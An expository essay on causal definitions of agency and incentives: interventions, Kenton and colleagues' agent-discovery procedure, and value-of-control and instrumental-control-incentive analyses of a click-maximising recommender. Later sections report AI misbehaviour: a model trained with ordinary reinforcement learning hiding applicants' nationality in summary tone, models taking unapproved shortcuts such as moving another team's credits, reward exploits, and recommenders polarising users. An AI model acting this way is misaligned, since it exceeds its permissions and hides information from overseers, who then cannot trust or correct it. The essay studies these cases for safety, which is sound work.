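One also has to condition on everything that guided the agent's choice. If nobody recorded how busy the server was, the log can't separate the effect of restarting from the effect of traffic. Chang and Geng prove a similar result for learning from rewards. When a hidden cause produces both X and Y, a learner whose rewards depend only on X and Y has no reason to reject the idea that X causes Y. Letting a random number generator decide when to restart the server would separate the effect of restarting from that of traffic.

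The Bayesian control rule satisfies this requirement as long as the agent remembers what it saw. Its past observations are already part of the calculation, so its past actions add no further information about the world. But suppose a language model looks into the glass boxes and writes down "open box 1". After a long task, its input still has room for the note but not for what it saw. The note is now good evidence that the prize is in box 1, and treating it as an intervention would waste that evidence. An agent should therefore treat a past action as an intervention only if it still has the information that led to the action.

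### The universe without an outside

If an agent's choice depends on its inputs and program, a model can include an equation for that choice, along with equations for everything that shaped the inputs and program. In a 1996 lecture, *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (Pearl, 2009), the computer scientist Judea Pearl imagined Bertrand Russell objecting that an intervention compares two models of the world, each with a different equation removed, when there is only one world and all its equations hold. If the model includes the whole universe, nothing remains outside it to intervene, and Pearl conceded that in this case "causality disappears because interventions disappear".

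He replied that scientists almost never study the whole universe. They pick out a piece to study and treat the rest as background, and an intervention is a change that reaches the piece from the background. He illustrated this with a drawing by Descartes of a person looking at an object and moving a hand. If we study the object, the movement of the hand causes a ray of light to change its angle, but if we study the brain, the ray causes the hand to move.

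An agent that models itself can't assume it has the scientist's outside position. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent counts its own choice as evidence, which Meulemans and colleagues regard as correct. If other agents run a similar program, its choice is a reasonable guide to theirs.

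This can be consistent with the lesson of the prize and the frog, even though it seems to contradict it. The deluded model got a probability of 1 because it applied the expert's statistics to itself, when only the expert's choices are correlated with the prize's location. An agent with an accurate model of itself would know that its own choices are unrelated to the prize, so conditioning on one of them would give 0.5. An agent can therefore safely condition on its own action if it knows what its actions depend on. If it has learned only from others, treating the action as an intervention protects it from the deluded model's mistake.

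The two methods still disagree when an agent's choice really is correlated with something it doesn't affect. Meulemans and colleagues discuss a case in which two copies of an AI play a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the other copy cooperates with probability q, and this copy's choice can't change q, then

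Cooperate: 3q  
Defect: 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1

Defecting is better for every value of q. But identical copies in identical situations make the same choice, so an agent that conditions on its choice expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting. These two ways of reasoning disagree in the same way in Newcomb's problem.

In Pearl's terms, the two answers correspond to different places to draw the model's boundary. If we treat one copy's choice as an input from outside the model, the other copy is part of the fixed surroundings, and defecting is better. If we instead treat the program that both copies run as the input, it sets both choices, and cooperating is better. Every usable model has a boundary somewhere, so needing one is not an objection to either answer.

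The choice of boundary isn't arbitrary, however. An input should have no unacknowledged connection with what is inside the model, and the server log had one. A boundary around one copy also fails this test, because the shared program determines both copies' choices. A defender of defecting can correctly reply that do(defect) describes a hypothetical change to one copy only, and that the other would carry on as before. But neither copy could make that change by running its program, so somebody would have to tamper with one of them from outside.

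## The mouse, the cheese and the causal definition of an agent

A causal influence diagram marks some variables as an agent's decisions, but modellers often just assume which ones they are. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) wanted to identify them by experiment. Their paper, *Discovering Agents*, defines agents in causal terms, using the example of a mouse on the middle square of three. The mouse can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and the mouse has to choose without seeing it.

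If the mouse steps right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it steps left, the probability is 0.3. If somebody moves the cheese so that the probability of its being on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.1, these two chances swap, and a hungry mouse that knows of the change will start stepping left. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

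### Mechanism variables

The mouse's world has three ordinary variables:

Choice := left or right, according to the mouse's rule  
Position := Choice with probability p, otherwise the opposite side  
Meal := yes with probability q if Position is right, 1 − q if it is left

Normally p and q would be fixed numbers, here 0.75 and 0.9. Kenton and colleagues turn them and the mouse's rule into mechanism variables. A mechanism variable represents the rule or distribution that determines another variable's value, and each ordinary variable has exactly one. The idea comes from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). In the mouse's graph, arrows run from p and q to the mouse's rule, because changing either number can change the rule.

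There are now two ways to intervene. If somebody picks up the mouse and puts it on the left, they change its position once, and its rule stays the same. If they change the ice permanently, the mouse can learn about the change and adapt. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse on the ice repeatedly, with the mouse learning only from earlier trials. To intervene on q, an experimenter changes the odds in every trial, waits for the mouse's behavior to stabilize, and then works out its new rule from many choices.

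Pearl assumed that one could change any mechanism in a model without changing the others. This assumption fails for the mouse, because moving the cheese changes the equation for its choice. Kenton and colleagues use such failures to find agents. They restore Pearl's assumption at a higher level, where p, q and the rule have their own equations, and an intervention can replace one of these equations without changing the others.

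### Wanting the cheese and wanting to be on the right

The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese:

| Chance of landing where it steps (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Chance of a meal, stepping right | Chance of a meal, stepping left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

But the mouse cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese. An experimenter could show this by handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, and letting the mouse learn this. The ice would then not affect how much cheese the mouse gets, so the mouse's rule would stop responding to p.

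Kenton and colleagues call an arrow "terminal" when it marks something as valued for itself. An arrow from one mechanism variable to another must pass two tests to be terminal. The second mechanism must still respond to the first when the first's ordinary variable no longer affects anything, and it must stop responding when its own ordinary variable no longer affects anything. The arrow from q to the mouse's rule passes both. Nothing in the model depends on the meal, so the first test changes nothing. In the second, the mouse's choice no longer affects where it lands, so the mouse has no reason to adapt. The arrow from p fails the first test.

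### Finding the decisions and utilities

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Pick two variables, hold all the others fixed by intervention, and vary the first. If the second responds, draw an arrow to it from the first. Do this for every ordered pair, including mechanism variables. The mouse's six variables make 30 pairs.
2. Apply the two tests to each arrow between mechanism variables, and mark the terminal ones.
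3. Where a terminal arrow runs from one mechanism to another, label the first one's ordinary variable a utility and the second one's a decision.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect their mechanisms.

For the mouse, this makes the choice a decision and the meal a utility, while the position is neither.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct diagram under five assumptions. Three of them idealize the agent and the experiment. The proof assumes that agents always choose the best rule for their utility, whatever the experimenters change, and that they break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch rules for no reason. It also assumes that the experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like.

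The fourth assumption is that each agent's decisions and utilities are connected to one another and separate from those of other agents. It fails when a robot and a human share a goal, and the procedure then wrongly treats them as one agent.

The fifth assumption is that only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows point to. Kenton and colleagues call this a weak form of the usual assumption that mechanisms are independent. Their proof that the procedure never labels anything else as a decision relies directly on it, so the theorem can't be used to settle whether a system could pass the tests without deciding anything.

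### The actor and the critic

Kenton and colleagues use the procedure to clear up a confusion about actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic's utility depends on how accurate its predictions are, while the actor's utility is the reward the critic predicts for the chosen action.

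In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether causal influence diagrams were reliable, because one apparently reasonable diagram of this system showed the critic as the only agent. According to that diagram, the system was not trying to influence the world or its reward, although in practice such systems learn to do so.

Suppose pressing a red button earns a reward of 5 and pressing a blue one earns 2. The critic learns these numbers and the actor presses red. Engineers then reduce the reward for red to 1. If they hold the critic's predictions at 5 and 2, the actor keeps pressing red. If they let the critic learn, it predicts 1 and 2, and the actor switches to blue. The critic's rule changes because the rewards changed, and the actor's rule changes because the critic's rule did. The procedure therefore finds two agents, one of which the faulty diagram had left out.

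Kenton and colleagues also suggested a coarser diagram that omits the critic and shows a single agent choosing actions to get reward. This diagram correctly implies that the system tries to influence the world, but they did not show that it was a valid simplification. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, have since proved that it is. They showed that every intervention in the coarse model corresponds to one in the detailed model, and that the two models predict the same results.

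### Who chooses the variables?

If the same system can contain one agent or two, the number seems to depend on the modeller. Kenton and colleagues give another example, in which a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds it, and its readings are correct or incorrect. When the model includes all three variables (blueprint, thermometer and correctness), the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes a decision, because people would have built a different one if they had measured temperature on a different scale. If the modeller leaves out only correctness, the thermometer becomes a utility.

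Kenton and colleagues accept this and say that "decision" and "utility" have meaning only relative to a choice of variables. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues go further and argue that any measurement of agency depends on an arbitrary choice of reference frame, which includes the causal variables and the boundary drawn around the system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

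"Arbitrary" seems too strong. All three thermometer diagrams are compatible with the same story, in which somebody designed the thermometer to give correct readings. As with Woodward's direct causes, the modeller chooses the question and then answers it by experiment. A poor choice can still mislead people about what an agent wants. If we leave the meal out of the mouse's model, the mouse seems to value the right-hand square for its own sake, and we will be surprised when the cheese moves and the mouse goes left.

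MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) add in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the modeller has to label the mechanism variables by hand. The original paper has a partial answer for situations that repeat. When a gambler plays a slot machine many times, the choice in one round depends on the choices and winnings in earlier rounds. The modeller can build the mechanism variables by merging those earlier rounds, so that they represent actual events and not just labels.

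### Can the system learn of the change?

Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would keep working as before, so by this definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, while the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer changes. They accept that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but think it shows where simple agents get much of their goal-directedness.

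A system can also fail the test because its rule is already good enough. MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that can see which side the cheese is on. "Go towards the cheese" is the best rule for this mouse whether q is 0.9 or 0.1, so putting the cheese on the left more often wouldn't change the rule. The experimenter would need a different intervention, such as making the floor so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the side it stepped away from.

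Language models raise the same difficulty. In a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that these models can learn some things from a prompt. Suppose a prompt warns a model that a copying tool now deletes files, and the model stops using it. If the warning counts as part of the model's input, its policy hasn't changed, just as the mouse's policy doesn't change when it sees the cheese. If the warning is only the experimenters' way to inform the model of a change in the world, the policy has adapted. The second description is more useful for safety, because overseers want to know whether a model will try another route to its goal when they block the first.

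### Rocks, thermostats and degrees of agency

Almost anything can be described as pursuing a goal. Abel and colleagues point out that one could say a rock wants to roll downhill, or that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees wants the room to be at 20 degrees. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond note that every variable is a perfect agent for a constant utility, since every action is then equally good. They call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. That excludes the rock, but a very simple device may still qualify if we include its designers. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on that of Kenton and colleagues, and also requires a system to be able to represent how actions relate to outcomes.

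Another response treats agency as a matter of degree. MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random. A mouse that sees the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, compared with 0.69 for one that always does and 0 for one that moves at random. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to occur by chance.

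This measure doesn't replace the test for adaptation. A clockwork mouse that always rolled towards cheese would get the top score, even if it would keep doing so after every piece of cheese had become a trap. The score measures how well a goal predicts what the mouse does now, while the test checks what the mouse would do if its actions had different results.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. If all the mouse's options lead to the same result, we can't tell from its behaviour whether it wants that result. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

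More experiments can answer some of these questions. Replacing the cheese with bread would help show whether the mouse wants cheese in particular or food in general, provided the model has separate variables for cheese and food. But no finite set of experiments will distinguish every pair of goals one could describe, so anyone making a claim about what an agent wants should say which alternatives the experiments ruled out.

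### Predicting an agent by watching it

Often nobody can run these experiments on an AI system before using it, so overseers have only records of what it has done. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what we can infer from such records. They make the generous assumptions that the AI chooses whatever is best according to its own causal model of the world, that we know what it is trying to achieve, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where we have watched it.

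In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. With the numbers they use, 40% of patients do well on the first treatment and 60% on the second, so the AI prefers the second. Now the hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Only 40% of the original patients had that blood pressure naturally:

| | Had this blood pressure and did well | Had this blood pressure and did badly | Had a different blood pressure |
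|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Second treatment | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The records don't show how the 60% in the last column would have done if a drug had changed their blood pressure. All of them might have done well, or none, so the success rate with the new drug could be anywhere from 20% to 80% for the first treatment, and from 40% to 100% for the second. Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that fit all the records. In one, the success rates would be 20% and 80%, so an AI with this model would choose the second treatment. In the other, they would be 80% and 40%, so the AI would choose the first. Nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has.

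Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when records rule out a decision under an intervention like this one. Ruling one out is easier if the new condition was already common among the original patients, because the last column is then smaller, and if we have watched the AI in several environments. But if the AI learns only that something has changed, and we don't know how it understands the change, then its past behaviour rules out nothing. They also prove that behaviour alone can't show whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, when fairness is defined by how a person would have fared as a member of a different group.

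These results apply to an observer who only watches, whereas Kenton and colleagues' experimenter can intervene. Different causal models can fit the same observations, as the two barometer models do, and here the unknown model is the one that guides the AI. Even if we know that a mouse wants cheese, we may not be able to predict what it will do on a new kind of floor, because that also depends on what it believes about the floor.

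### Defining causes by agents and agents by causes

The agency theory explains causes in terms of agents, and Kenton and colleagues explain agents in terms of causes, so together the two definitions look circular.

They describe agents somewhat differently, however. Menzies and Price needed the agent's act to make a fresh start, whereas MacDermott and colleagues say in their post that an agent's decision need not be free from causal influence. For them, an agent's behaviour must depend on its consequences. The experimenter who sets the needle to match the pressure could easily be an agent in this sense, for instance if they do it to keep the barometer accurate and would stop if that no longer worked. But their acts would still be no good for testing whether the needle causes storms.

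Using Kenton and colleagues' definition to explain what the agency theory means by an agent is circular if both definitions are taken as reductive analyses. Saying that the ice affects where the mouse lands would then mean that an agent could use the ice to influence where the mouse lands. An agent, in turn, would be a system whose policy changes because the effects of its actions have changed. But this "because" is causal, so we would have to explain it in terms of a second agent, who could change the first one's policy by changing those effects. We would then have to explain what makes the second one an agent, and so on. The circle is vicious because someone who started without either concept could never acquire one of them this way.

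Giving up either reduction removes the problem. If we take causal relations as given and use them to define agents, the agency theory can still be true, though not as a definition of causation. It could explain how agents come to think in causal terms, which is how Price now sees his project. Since he allows himself causal language when describing our ancestors, he could even use Kenton and colleagues' definition to say which of them were agents.

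Alternatively, we could keep the agency theory as a reduction and treat Kenton and colleagues' definition as a test for recognising agents. We would then have to learn what agency is in some other way, such as from our own experience of acting, as Menzies and Price proposed. This also avoids the circle, but it is harder to defend because their 1993 theory still has trouble with the experimenter who watches the pressure.

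Kenton and colleagues need only the first option. Like Pearl, they define an intervention as the replacement of an equation, without mentioning an agent. A cold night that made the floor more slippery would change p just as well as an experimenter could. They do assume a clear procedure for setting and measuring each variable, including the mechanisms. This is often reasonable for a program that engineers can retrain and rerun in a simulator. It is much less safe for an AI system already working among people, where nobody can change how the world responds to its actions and wait for the system to settle.

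## The content recommender and causal incentives

A social media company trains a system to choose the posts that get the most clicks. Posts can change what users think, and users with strong opinions may click more. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that such a system "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable" and then shows you what it predicts you will click on. Carey, Langlois and colleagues use this case in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) to ask which parts of the world an agent has a reason to control.

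In the influence diagram, the choice of post is the decision and clicks are the utility. An information link runs from users' original opinions to the post, since the system has some idea of what users think before it chooses. Arrows run from the original opinions and the post to users' later opinions, and from there to clicks. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that everyone starts out moderate and that clicks depend only on the later opinion:

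Opinion := extreme with probability 0.6 if the post is polarising, moderate if it is neutral  
Click := yes with probability 0.9 if Opinion is extreme, 0.5 if it is moderate

A neutral post leaves everyone moderate, so half of the users click. A polarising post gets a click rate of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The best policy is therefore to polarise people, although the company never asked for that.

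### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

In 2021 Everitt and colleagues gave exact definitions of two ways in which an agent can be interested in a variable. A variable X has positive value of control if the agent could do better by setting X however it liked, in addition to making its usual decision:

max over π and g of E(U_g) > max over π of E(U)

Here π is the agent's policy, E(U) is its expected total utility, and g is a soft intervention on X. If the recommender could set opinions directly, it would make everyone extreme and get a click rate of 0.9. That is more than 0.74, so opinion has positive value of control.

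There is an instrumental control incentive on X if the agent's decision affects its utility by way of X. Let X_d be the value X would have if the agent chose d. The definition requires that, for every optimal policy, there is some situation the agent could find itself in and some alternative decision d for which

E(U with X held at X_d) ≠ E(U)

Both expectations are for that situation, and the agent's actual decision is the same in both. If the recommender shows the polarising post but opinions stay where the neutral post would have left them, the click rate is 0.5 instead of 0.74, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, describes this as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. There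 is an incentive if the first copy affects utility.

Each definition has a test that needs only the diagram. The test for an instrumental control incentive is whether a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility. The test for value of control is whether a path runs from X to a utility after deleting any information links that can't help the agent decide. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows why the deletion matters. In its example, a system recommends how many calories a person should eat, using the step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance calculated from that count. The estimate adds no information to the step count, so the system would gain nothing by controlling the estimate, even though a path runs from it through the recommendation to the person's fitness. Better tracker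 firmware would help, because it would make the step count more accurate.

We can try both tests on the recommender after adding two variables. The first is a national scandal, which can make users extreme regardless of which posts they see. The second is how much users quarrel with their families, which increases when they become extreme.

| | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|
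| Users' later opinions | Yes | Yes |
| National scandal | Yes | No |
| Family quarrels | No | No |

The recommender would get more clicks from a scandal, but it can't cause one. It does cause quarrels, but only as a side effect, since quarrels don't affect clicks.

The incentive can arise only if the diagram contains the required path, and whenever it does, some choice of numbers will produce the incentive. Carey and colleagues prove the second claim for instrumental control incentives by letting every variable on the path copy the one before it. The best decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1, but if X is held at the value it would have had under decision 0, the utility is 0. A path doesn't guarantee an incentive in every case, though. If moderate and extreme users clicked equally often, the recommender would have no incentive to change their opinions, even though its diagram could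 stay the same.

An instrumental control incentive also doesn't mean that the best policy will exploit it. Suppose the system can also show a joke, which leaves opinions moderate and gets clicks from 80% of moderate users, but would get clicks from 95% of extreme users. The joke's click rate of 0.8 is higher than the polarising post's 0.74, so the best policy now leaves opinions alone. But if users saw the joke while holding the opinions that the polarising post would have given them, the click rate would be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.89. This differs from 0.8, so the incentive still exists under the definition.

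*Incentives from a causal perspective* says that a related test by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner leads to the same condition on the diagram as the instrumental control incentive. Their test is whether the agent would act differently if its decision didn't influence the variable. When the joke is available, however, the two give different answers, because the system would choose the joke even if posts had no effect on opinions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test better shows whether the system is polarising people to get clicks. The instrumental control incentive is more useful as a warning that the system might start to do so, for instance if there were no more jokes to show.

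### The opponent's resignation

In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues had one such concept, the intervention incentive, which they defined as positive value of control. Carey and colleagues object with the example of an AI that plays chess. It would win if its opponent resigned at once, so by this definition it always has an intervention incentive on that resignation, whether or not it can do anything to bring it about. They wanted to describe the incentives that shape an agent's decisions, and an outcome the agent can't influence doesn't shape them.

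The 2019 paper had already described the problem. It remarks that we may wish gravity were weaker, but there isn't much we can do about it. It also gives a reason to take such wishes seriously: diagrams only approximate reality. For example, people have found sequences of moves in a Super Mario game that make it run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use such a sequence to give itself a high score without finishing the game, even though no modeller had thought to include that route in the diagram.

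Everitt and colleagues therefore kept both ideas in 2021. They returned to the name "value of control", which decision analysts already used, and added the instrumental control incentive. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, their summary of this work, explains that value of control concerns what an agent wants to control, while an instrumental control incentive requires that the agent can also control it.

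An example from the 2019 paper shows what the newer idea adds. Suppose a company rewards a question-answering system for correct predictions. If the system predicts that a firm will go bankrupt, investors may panic and make the prediction come true. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed tossing a coin after each question. If it lands heads, people read the answer, but the system's reward is zero whatever happens. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later checks it against events and rewards the system for accuracy.

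After tails, the state of the world still affects the reward, so that state has positive value of control, and by the 2019 definition the system has an incentive to influence it. But an answer that nobody reads can't influence the world, so by the newer definition there is no instrumental control incentive. After heads, there is no incentive of either kind. The 2019 paper therefore has to explain the design's safety by saying that whenever the system has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability, whereas under the newer definition it never has the incentive.

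Value of control can also be zero when there is an incentive under the newer definition. Suppose the polarising post made every user extreme, not just 60% of them. The click rate would be 0.9, and being able to set opinions directly would not raise it, so opinion would have no value of control. There would still be an instrumental control incentive, because the click rate would fall to 0.5 if opinions stayed moderate. An auditor who calculated only the value of control would miss this incentive because the system could already make every user extreme.

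### Interventionism and agency in the two definitions

Value of control resembles interventionism, because it depends on what would happen if something changed X, whether or not any agent could make that change. The instrumental control incentive depends on whether X is a means by which an agent can affect its utility, which makes it similar to the agency theory. The chess example fits this parallel, since an opponent's resignation would cause a win but isn't a means the player can use.

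Menzies and Price would count a resignation as a cause of winning even if no player could bring it about, just as they counted friction between continental plates as a cause of earthquakes. An instrumental control incentive, by contrast, depends on what one particular agent can do, so it is closer to Collingwood's view that causes vary from person to person than to theirs.

Value of control is also different from causation. If the polarising post has already made everyone extreme, opinions still cause clicks, but they have no value of control because no further change would help.

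The instrumental control incentive is defined by an intervention that nobody could carry out on a real user. To calculate it, we leave the polarising post on the screen but hold the user's opinions where the neutral post would have left them. Woodward uses the same procedure to find a contributing cause. Carey and colleagues point out that statisticians already call the resulting quantity the natural indirect effect.

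Both definitions are therefore interventionist, but they differ in who makes the change and what we compare it with. For value of control, we imagine giving the agent a new power over X and compare the result with the best it could do without that power. For an instrumental control incentive, the change comes from the agent's own decision, and we compare it with another decision available to the agent. Everitt and colleagues don't need an agency theory of what causes are in order to restrict their attention to what an agent can do. Like Kenton and colleagues, they avoid circularity by taking the causal model as given.

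Because of that comparison, the answer depends on which options the modeller lists. Suppose the company has only two posts, and each makes 60% of users extreme. The click rate is 0.74 for both, and it remains 0.74 if users see one post but hold the opinions the other would have given them. The system then has no instrumental control incentive on opinion, even though it radicalises most of its users whichever post it shows.

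### Scoring clicks by the original opinions

The company can't easily stop posts from affecting opinions, but it can change how it rewards the system. Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks a model predicts from users' original opinions. There is then no arrow from later opinions to the utility, so the instrumental control incentive disappears.

In the simple example, every post now scores 0.5, because everyone was originally moderate. The system therefore has no reason to prefer or avoid the polarising post. If it chose at random, half of the users would see the polarising post and 30% of all users would become extreme. Preventing this would take an additional measure, such as a penalty for side effects.

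The change helps more when manipulation requires giving up some clicks at first. Koen Holtman, who has proposed similar designs, gives an example in a comment on a post discussed below. A system picks five posts and shows them to a user one at a time, stopping when the user doesn't click. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but anyone who does becomes so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. Five cat posts get about 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts get 2. A system that scores clicks by users' original opinions leaves out the new fondness, so it gives the pandas a score of only about 0.66 clicks and chooses cats.

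In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argue that this method can fail even where it seems to apply. They imagine a mobile game that chooses an opponent for each new player and makes money by selling weapons. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive mace concludes that the mace is better than a cheaper sword, although the two are equally good. The designers therefore tell the system to predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons, with everything else unchanged.

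But watching a mace in action also teaches the player how to use one. In the game's records, every player who learned to use a mace also came to overrate it, so the records don't show what a player with the skill but without the new ranking would buy. They fit both a model that predicts this player would buy the sword and one that predicts the mace. If the system learns the second model, it will keep matching new players against opponents with maces, as it did before the change.

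Replying to the post, Everitt agreed that an agent with no control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect. He and his colleagues had just added the word "instrumental" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater, because a system could learn to behave as though it were manipulating the variable on purpose. This seems right. In the diagram, the score ignores users' new opinions, but in the mace example the trained system uses players' new skills as a stand-in for them, so the score no longer matches the diagram.

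Carey and colleagues had warned that a missing incentive makes little practical difference if another variable can act as a proxy. They also noted that the model predicting clicks must not have learned the effects of changed opinions, and suggested training it on data in which each user sees only one post. Holtman thinks this would work but would leave very little training data. He adds that a real platform has to guess opinions from past clicks, pooled across many users, and so would struggle to separate users' original opinions from those its posts have taught them.

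### Two diagrams with the same statistics

Everitt and colleagues support their insistence on causal diagrams with a pair of diagrams that give identical probabilities under every policy, although only one shows the right incentives. We can build a similar pair for the recommender by reversing the arrow between opinions and clicks. In the new diagram, people first decide whether to click, and clicking then affects what they think:

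Click := yes with probability 0.74 if the post is polarising, 0.5 if it is neutral  
Opinion := moderate if the post is neutral; if it is polarising, extreme with probability 0.73 after a click and 0.23 otherwise

Up to rounding, these equations give every combination of opinion and click the same probability as the original ones, whichever post the system shows. For example, under both sets of equations, 54% of users who see the polarising post become extreme and click. But no path now runs from opinion to clicks. Opinion therefore has no value of control, the system has no instrumental control incentive on it, and radical opinions are now a side effect of pursuing clicks.

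With the two barometer models, moving the needle for a few days would show which was right. Here, even years of assigning posts at random would not tell the company which diagram is right, because both predict the same results for every possible choice of post. To find out, the company would have to change opinions in some other way, or find an outside event that changed them, and see whether people clicked more.

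Either diagram is enough to work out which post gets the most clicks, but the difference between them matters for protecting users. Suppose the company adds a feature that keeps users moderate after they see a polarising post. If clicking causes extreme opinions, the feature doesn't reduce clicks, and the system has no incentive to work around it. If extreme opinions cause clicks, the click rate falls from 0.74 to 0.5, and further training will reward any way of making people extreme that the feature fails to block.

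### From diagrams to trained systems

These definitions assume that the agent follows an optimal policy. Carey and colleagues put this more modestly, assuming that an agent is smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals. A real recommender might never show enough polarising posts to learn that they work. The tests also assume that the agent makes a single decision. With several decisions, it is harder to tell which observations can matter. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) describes his results on that question as only a step towards a complete test.

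In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to remove an instrumental control incentive from a language model and then checked how the model behaved. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each step for everything that follows from it, while their method rewards a step only for its immediate results and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. They prove that an agent trained this way has no instrumental control incentive on any state or reward after the current step, whereas an ordinary agent has one on all of them. They describe the recommender that scores clicks by original opinions as a special case.

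In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones. Changing only the nationality made this model's decisions much less accurate, but made no difference to a model trained with the new method.

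The hidden signals came back when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision. This is expected from the diagram, because the summary could again affect its own reward through the decision.

Another result fits the theory less well. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality in the summary instead of penalising it for doing so. The ordinarily trained model still didn't mention nationality and kept hiding it in the tone. They think the model was already so unlikely to mention nationality that training didn't change this. They also warn that removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a model may have learned goals that this stage of training doesn't reward.

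*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether ten language models follow incentives that come from their tasks. In one task, a model has to stop a cloud service from slowing down when its budget runs short. The model can follow the official procedure or take a shortcut by taking credits from another team without approval. Across seven tasks of this kind, with eight versions of each, the models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

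The difference between two of the versions is close to deleting an arrow from an influence diagram. The rules allowed the shortcut in both, but it helped complete the task in only one. The models took it in about 8% of runs when it was useful and 0.5% when it wasn't. Usefulness also mattered when the rules forbade the shortcut. Models broke the rules in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure worked, and in 37 of 210 when the experimenters had blocked it. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference.

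So incentives had an effect, but it varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash took shortcuts in 17.3% of its runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. When the official procedure was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, but GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. If completing the task is the only utility in the diagram, GPT-5.5 acted against its incentives. But it may have given more weight to obeying the rules, in which case the diagram left out one of its utilities. We can't tell which from its behaviour in these runs.

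Writing a reward into a prompt doesn't necessarily give a model a new utility. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran two models on 60 tasks, for 240 runs in all, and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. A diagram that treated the promised reward as the model's utility would probably have been wrong.

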